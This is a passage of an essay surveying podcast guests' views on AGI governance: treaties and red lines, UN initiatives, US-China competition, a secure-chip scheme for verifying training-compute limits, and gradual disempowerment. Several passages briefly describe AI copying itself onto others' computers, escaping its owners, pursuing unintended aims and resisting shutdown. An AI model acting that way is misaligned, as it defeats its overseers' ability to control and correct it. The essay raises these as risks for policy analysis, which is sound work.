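But the chemical weapons treaty bans only some uses of chemicals. It permits chlorine for purifying drinking water, for example, and forbids its use as a weapon, as in the First World War. States could likewise forbid an AI to copy itself onto other people's computers without restricting medical AI. Beridze's contrast is therefore a weaker argument against red lines than against a general ban. It is still stronger against some red lines than others, because many governments would like AI that can break into a rival's systems, while few want AI that escapes its owners.

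The comparison also fails on inspection. An inspector can measure how much of a chemical is in a tank. But a model that finds security holes for a defender can also find them for an attacker, and anyone who steals the model's file can copy it. Inspectors would have to monitor how people use a model as well as who owns one.

### Who should write the rules?

In The Trajectory's *A Multi-Pronged Approach to Pre-AGI Coordination*, Xue Lan, a public policy scholar and dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes governance as an adaptive network rather than the job of any single body. The UN can set frameworks among states, while companies, AI safety institutes and industry associations add their own layers.

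He favours "agile governance" within countries too. In a conversation with US Senator Bernie Sanders that Tsinghua University published, he said that regulators will always be slower than the technology, so they should act quickly and fill gaps later instead of trying to make rules complete and exact from the start. He also wants governments and companies to work on the risks together instead of trying to outmanoeuvre each other.

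This approach can begin before the superpowers agree on anything, which is a great advantage. It suits mistakes that people can correct, such as a badly drafted rule on labelling AI-made images, but not the loss of control that worries Russell, which nobody could reverse. He wants enforceable limits in place beforehand. Overlapping layers also make it easy for each body to assume that another is checking.

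The host of Sinica's *Agile Governance* asked Xue whether the Chinese approach could work in liberal democracies. The question is fair because cooperation with officials means something different to companies that have lived through a crackdown, as China's technology firms did in 2021. Still, Xue and Russell are not in opposite camps. Both served on an expert panel on AGI formed for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, according to The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*.

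Stephen Ibaraki founded AI for Good, an initiative of the UN's telecommunications agency. Faggella titled his interview with Ibaraki *The Beginning of AGI Global Coordination*. The UN's main asset is its membership, since countries with no AI industry would still live with the consequences of AGI and have few other places to be heard. But the UN cannot force its strongest members to do anything. Beridze's point also applies here, because those members want the technology for themselves.

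Craig Mundie, formerly Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer, would start with business. His episode is subtitled "Industry First, Regulators Later". According to Faggella's notes, the two discussed how governance could grow from the bottom up, through commercial pressure and collaboration between companies in different countries. Mundie hopes this would lead to humans and AI developing together instead of fighting.

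Commercial pressure can do a lot to make AI safer when the customer is at risk. A bank will not buy an AI agent that leaks its clients' account details, and a company that sells to 40 countries would rather meet one standard than 40. But customers have little reason to pay for the safety of people who never bought the product, and those people would suffer most of the harm from an engineered disease or an AI beyond anyone's control.

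Aza Raskin, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, makes the other half of the case against Mundie. Faggella lists Mundie's interview as reading for Raskin's. In The Trajectory's notes, Raskin describes AI as part of a wider pattern in which a technology confers new power, people race to exploit it, and the race tends to end badly if they don't coordinate. On this account, the commercial pressure that Mundie relies on also drives the race. Raskin also worries that AI can manipulate the language and relationships people need in order to coordinate. If he is right, coordination will become harder the longer people wait.

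In his diagnosis, Raskin doesn't say which institution should coordinate. He argued in Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win* that it is not too late to change course.

### How much time is there?

Much of the disagreement is about timing. When Leahy spoke to Everlast AI in October 2025, he thought perhaps only 18 months remained before a point of no return, which would fall in spring 2027. On that timetable, starting with industry and bringing in regulators later would be reckless, and even a treaty would probably arrive too late.

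Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford and the author of *The Precipice*, expects a longer wait for AGI. In an interview that Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he said it could easily be more than a decade away. He thought that AI improving itself probably would not set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway rise in ability, but he took the possibility seriously. Even a one-in-ten chance of an explosion would give a government good reason to prepare for one.

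Ord's interview with Faggella on The Trajectory, *Crucial Updates on the Evolving AGI Risk Landscape*, dealt mainly with changes in how companies train and deploy AI. One such change complicates Yudkowsky's plan. Developers can now make a model more capable by using more computing power each time it answers, which Ord told 80,000 Hours would create inequality between those who can pay and those who cannot. Inspectors who counted only the computing used in training would underestimate what a model could do, so monitored data centres would have to report on everyday use as well.

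Sébastien Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, opened The Trajectory's governance series with *Keeping a Pulse on AGI's Takeoff*. Tracking AI's progress is useful to every guest here, because a government that can see how fast AI is improving does not have to choose between Leahy's forecast and Ord's in advance. But the laboratories hold most of the evidence, and a warning is useful only if someone has the authority and time to act on it.

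### What had advanced by late 2026

Red lines and compulsory testing made the most progress, though mainly in speeches and joint statements. On 7 September 2026, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned the Human Rights Council that a few men had nearly unchecked control of AI. He asked states to agree on red lines, according to Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). He also wanted independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Verification would address part of the prisoner's dilemma by making violations more likely to be detected, but it leaves open who would penalize them.

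Two weeks later, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered the statement on 22 September. On the same day, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any global plan to control AI and would promote the technology instead of restraining it (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). France's president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted more capacity to audit AI models but acknowledged that a race to build them was under way.

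Trump's refusal matters more than the number of signatures on the other side. Testing rules in 21 countries could still affect American companies that want to sell there, which could strengthen the commercial pressure Mundie counts on. But the rules could not stop a laboratory from building a dangerous model and using it in its own country.

The ban that has come closest to formal negotiation covers autonomous weapons, a much narrower target than AGI. At a New York forum in September, ministers and UN officials urged states to begin talks on a binding treaty that November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Tegmark's institute co-sponsored the forum with six governments and several other organizations. Beridze's warning applies even to this ban, since armed forces want autonomous weapons, whereas they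 no longer wanted mustard gas.

The UN now regularly hosts discussions of the subject. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance devoted a session in July to *Safe, secure and trustworthy AI*. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. He was speaking at an AI safety summit in Barbados, where participants also wanted shared computing power for poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres also called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, a modest request that both Xue and Russell could support.

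Guterres is stepping down after a decade and will be out of office when the year ends. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of the next secretary-general critical. His successor will inherit the deadline and face an American president who has already rejected global control.

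## Guests on the United States, China and the power of states

Donald Trump rejects global control of AI, but his government negotiates with China about it. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI, but Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In the same week Washington tightened its limits on the chips and rented computing power that Chinese companies can get, and Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

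Faggella's security guests disagree about how much further the United States and China could go. Two other guests, David Duvenaud and Joshua Clymer, warn that whichever country comes out ahead, its people, and perhaps its government, may not be in charge afterwards.

### Block the rival, outpace it or talk to it?

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, Canadian researchers who co-founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, are the guests most distrustful of China. In Faggella's *What Makes US-China Alignment Around AGI So Hard*, they explain why they think trusting China on AGI is dangerous and describe continuing espionage in Western laboratories. They discuss tamper-proof chips as a way for one party to verify that another is keeping an agreement. They also argue that slowing China down may be vital for safe alignment, which means making an AI pursue the goals its builders intend.

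Slowing China would presumably help safety by giving the leading developer more time. A developer with a two-year lead could spend a year of it on safety and still finish first. But this works only if the developer does spend the time on safety and its lead is real. If spies can copy a finished model, racing ahead gains the United States little, so the Harrises' warning about espionage is a reason to secure the laboratories before speeding them up.

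Slowing a rival can also be dangerous. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a country falling behind in a race for decisive military technology has a strong incentive to attack before the leader's advantage becomes permanent. It is hard to say whether the leader could avoid this by keeping its lead modest, because the rival would have to believe that the lead was modest.

Drew Cukor thinks blocking matters less than people suppose. He spent 25 years in the US Marine Corps and led Project Maven, the Pentagon's early effort to put AI to military use. In Faggella's *AI Adoption as a National Security Priority*, Cukor argues that the contest depends on adoption, and that the nation that most completely combines people and machines in daily life, industry and government will set the pace.

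Cukor's view has some historical support. Jim Mitre of the research organization RAND told a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) that adopting a new military technology has tended to matter more than inventing it. But he warned of an exception, a sudden breakthrough that lets one side disable the other before it can respond. Cukor is right if countries have years to put AGI to use, as they did with electricity, but if AGI produces one decisive weapon, the Harrises are right to worry about who gets it first.

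Brad Carson, who dissented at Faggella's New York symposium, is a former Under Secretary of the Army who now runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. According to Faggella's *AGI Competition with Civility and Understanding*, he stresses responsibility, understanding and restraint rather than winning at any cost, and the interview treats fear as a possible strategic liability. A frightened government may mistake a rival's defensive project for preparation for an attack and cut its own safety work to keep up. The Harrises could answer that some fears are accurate. Carson's advice is still useful to a government that distrusts China, since that government can learn what Chinese officials intend without taking their word for it.

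Faggella's *Avoiding an AI Race While Keeping America Strong* is an interview with Jack Shanahan, a three-star general who directed the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The two aims in its title can conflict, because strength that looks defensive in Washington may look threatening in Beijing. They conflict less over better-protected power grids, which threaten nobody, than over an AI that can shut down a rival's grid. Faggella also discussed both cooperation and competition with Mike Brown, a former head of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology.

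### Predd's five problems

Joel Predd, a senior engineer at RAND, starts from what governments do not know. In Faggella's *Competitive and Cooperative Dynamics of AGI*, he advises leaders to treat AGI as technically credible but deeply uncertain. They should assume that it will transform the world if it arrives, and recognize that AI is advancing faster than their capacity to govern it. With Mitre, he wrote a RAND paper in February 2025 that sets out five problems for national security. Mitre explained them to the senators:

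1. **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive capability, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back.
2. **Systemic shifts.** It might change what military power rests on, for example whether it is easier to hide forces or to find them, and so favour the countries that adapt best.
3. **Empowered nonexperts.** It might act as a "malicious mentor" and guide people without training through the steps of making a dangerous weapon.
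4. **Artificial entities.** It might operate beyond human control, pursue aims its designers did not intend and resist being turned off.
5. **Instability.** The race itself might cause a war, especially if one side misjudges how far ahead the other is.

The fifth problem could arise even if AGI is impossible. If China's leaders believe an American laboratory is a month from a decisive weapon, they may act on that belief even if the laboratory is making no progress. So someone who doubts that AGI will ever arrive still has reason to care about the race.

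The remedies can also conflict, as Mitre said in a talk recounted in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). If Washington sped up its own work to guard against a Chinese wonder weapon, for example, it would have less time to prevent a loss of control and would give Beijing more cause for alarm. Spreading AGI quickly through the economy, as Cukor advises, would help with systemic shifts but might give more people access to a malicious mentor.

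Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold to AGI unknown and "potentially unknowable". A treaty that took effect only once somebody had built AGI might therefore take effect too late or never, so negotiators would do better to limit something they can count.

### An example: a limit on large training runs

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody in either country may use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train a single model. The figures here are illustrative. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would take about 32,000 years to reach the limit. A developer who wanted to reach it in 100 days would need about 116,000 such chips, which would be hard to hide.

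Secure chips could check the limit in four steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret digital key into each chip, and inspectors enter the chip in a register.
2. The chip counts its operations, notes which other chips it exchanges data with, and uses the key to sign this record so that nobody can forge it.
3. Inspectors add up the records of chips that worked together and compare the total with the limit. They do not need to see the model or its training data.
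4. If someone opens the chip to change the count, the key erases itself. The chip can then no longer sign records, and inspectors go to find out why.

Someone could cheat by keeping chips off the register. 10,000 hidden chips would take more than three years to reach the limit, so inspectors could miss a small stock without disaster. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If they cut the requirement to a tenth, the same chips could train such a model in under four months. The two governments would have to lower the limit as methods improved and look for smaller and smaller stocks.

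American policy makes this verification harder in one respect. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it may buy under licence, while it tries to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese chip will contain a secure key only if China puts one in it. Export controls may slow China, as the Harrises want, but they also reduce the share of its computing that American-designed chips could monitor. China would also have reason to refuse such chips, since a component that sends data to inspectors might also send it to American spies. Engineers from both countries would probably have to design the component together and take apart chips picked at random.

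The November export rule might help a little. Data centres anywhere in the world will need an American licence to supply large amounts of advanced computing to companies based in China, as *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* explains. To comply, they have to know who their customers are and how much computing each one uses, which inspectors would also need to know. But China is unlikely to welcome a treaty built on a rule it condemned. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists export controls among the issues the two governments need to address for their talks to go well.

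The conditions in this table are inferences from the guests' positions and backgrounds, not demands they have made. The inferences about Shanahan and Brown are the least certain.

| Guest | What the guest would probably need before accepting the limit |
|---|---|
| Shanahan | The same limit on China, and freedom to strengthen US defences in other ways |
| The Harrises | Evidence from hardware instead of promises, better security in Western laboratories, and terms that do not help China catch up |
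| Cukor | No restriction on using the models that already exist |
| Carson | Equal rules and regular contact between officials, so that a false alarm does not end the deal |
| Brown | Room for the Pentagon to keep buying commercial AI, and a way out if China cheats |
| Predd | A limit that officials can measure and revise, and that does not ease one of the five problems by worsening another |

Cukor might be easier to persuade to accept a limit on training than he first appears. If adoption decides the contest with China, a limit would do little harm to the United States, because its companies, hospitals and armed forces could spend years learning to use the models they have.

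The Harrises would be harder to persuade because an equal limit favours whoever is behind. American developers would have to stop at the limit, while Chinese developers could continue until they caught up. A lower limit for China would preserve the American lead, but China would have no reason to sign. One reply is that the Harrises want to slow China for the sake of safe alignment. A limit that kept both countries from building an AI nobody could control would serve that purpose even if the American lead shrank.

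The Trump administration opposes even a pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", Bessent said on 8 September, as quoted by the Center for American Progress. Secure chips would partly address his concern if he meant that China would promise to stop and then cheat, but not if he meant that China would never agree. RAND's mathematical model of the race suggests that incentives will keep favouring faster development, though it leaves out much of the real competition. This is compatible with the Institute for Law & AI's view that both countries would probably be better off calling off the race, as in the prisoner's dilemma that Russell describes.

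Experts from the two countries still talk. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* describes quiet meetings of scientists and policy specialists on loss of control, cyberattacks, biological threats and terminology. Terminology matters because the two governments could not limit a "training run" until they agreed on what counts as one. For official talks in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings. A deal on chips would need both kinds of people from each country.

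### Would the winner still be in charge?

All of this assumes that the country that wins the race will control what it has won. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who once led a team at Anthropic, doubts it. He co-wrote the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, whose title refers to the slow loss of human influence as economies, states and culture come to need people less. He appeared on the show in Faggella's *What are Humans Even Good For in Five Years?* and explained the mechanism elsewhere, in an interview with 80,000 Hours. It works roughly like this:

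1. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work. Employers who keep humans in important jobs lose business, and eventually look irresponsible. Duvenaud compares letting a human perform surgery to handing the operation to a visitor on Take Your Kid to Work Day.
2. Educating people stops paying off, so companies and governments lose their economic reason to invest in universities and other institutions that build up human skills.
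3. The state draws its revenue from production that AI runs, and can also use AI as soldiers and officials. It loses less if citizens strike, refuse to pay tax or refuse to fight.
4. Rulers therefore have less reason to heed citizens. People without jobs have more time to protest, and a democracy that respects their rights may fall behind a government that restricts them.
5. AI also produces more and more of the culture, so people find it harder to form common aims and organize around them.

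An example shows why the third step matters. Suppose a government gets $80 of every $100 of its revenue from people's work. If half the workforce strikes, the government loses $40 and has to negotiate. If people's work provides only $5 of every $100, the same strike costs the government $2.50, and it can wait for the strike to end.

In Wiblin's summary, Duvenaud's central claim is that humans could lose control even if every AI faithfully followed the goals of the people operating it. Duvenaud estimates a 70 to 80 percent chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values. That estimate is a personal judgement, but the mechanism would be worth taking seriously even if the probability were much lower.

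This is a problem for anyone who wants to win the race, and especially for Cukor. He expects the nation that puts machines into daily life, industry and government most completely to win, but that nation would also go through Duvenaud's steps fastest. Cukor speaks of combining people and machines, and perhaps the people would keep the important decisions. But a general who waits for human approval may lose to a rival who doesn't. The winning state could be very powerful while its citizens had little say in it, and its leaders might depend on advice they could no longer check.

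One reply is that citizens can keep political power without economic power. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it remained one as the oil money came in. If voters secured their rights and a share of the income from AI before they lost their jobs, they might keep both. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because Norway still needs Norwegians to teach in its schools and serve in its army. A state that did not need its people at all would be new, and nobody knows how long its constitution would last.

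Economists might also reply that people could keep earning wages even if AI were better at everything, as long as computing power was scarce and more valuable for other work. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary may still employ one to free up time for legal work. But this argument doesn't show that the wages would be enough to live on. If AI companies could outbid people for land and energy, a person might have a job and still be unable to afford food.

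Duvenaud's argument gives states another reason to cooperate. In his account, much of the pressure to replace people with AI comes from competition, so two governments that trusted each other not to race could keep people in more jobs and public offices without fearing defeat. Limiting training runs would only partly help, since companies could still replace workers with existing models.

Joshua Clymer worries about failures that could come much sooner. He works on AI safety at Redwood Research and used to work at METR, which tests what advanced models can do. In Faggella's *Where Human Civilization Might Crumble First*, he discusses how pressure from AGI might break intelligence agencies, armed forces, technology laboratories and the secrecy that surrounds them.

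Each could fail in easily imagined ways, though the examples here are not Clymer's. An intelligence agency might misjudge how close a rival was to AGI and provoke the war that Mitre fears. Officers might let an AI choose targets because they had no time to check its choices. A laboratory might hand its research to AI faster than its staff could review the results. If only a few officials with security clearance knew about any of this, outside scientists could not warn them of a mistake. A country could therefore win the race to AGI and lose control of it within months, long before its citizens lost their jobs.

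Secrecy is the most difficult of the four because the Harrises have a good reason to want more of it. Publishing less makes a laboratory's work harder to steal, but it also makes mistakes there harder to correct. Governments could reduce this conflict by giving independent experts clearance to inspect the laboratories and the right to report to the legislature.

A defender of the race might answer that the United States has kept nuclear weapons secret and under civilian control since 1945. That record shows that institutions can manage a terrible technology for a long time, although they had several narrow escapes. An AGI may be harder to control because, unlike a warhead, it might not stay where its owners put it, and it might advise them and do much of the work of the people who are supposed to supervise it.

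The November agreement between Trump and Xi addresses one of these dangers, since Bessent said that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved". That person can stop a mistake if they have an hour and independent information, but will probably approve the AI's recommendation if they have only ten seconds to consider it.
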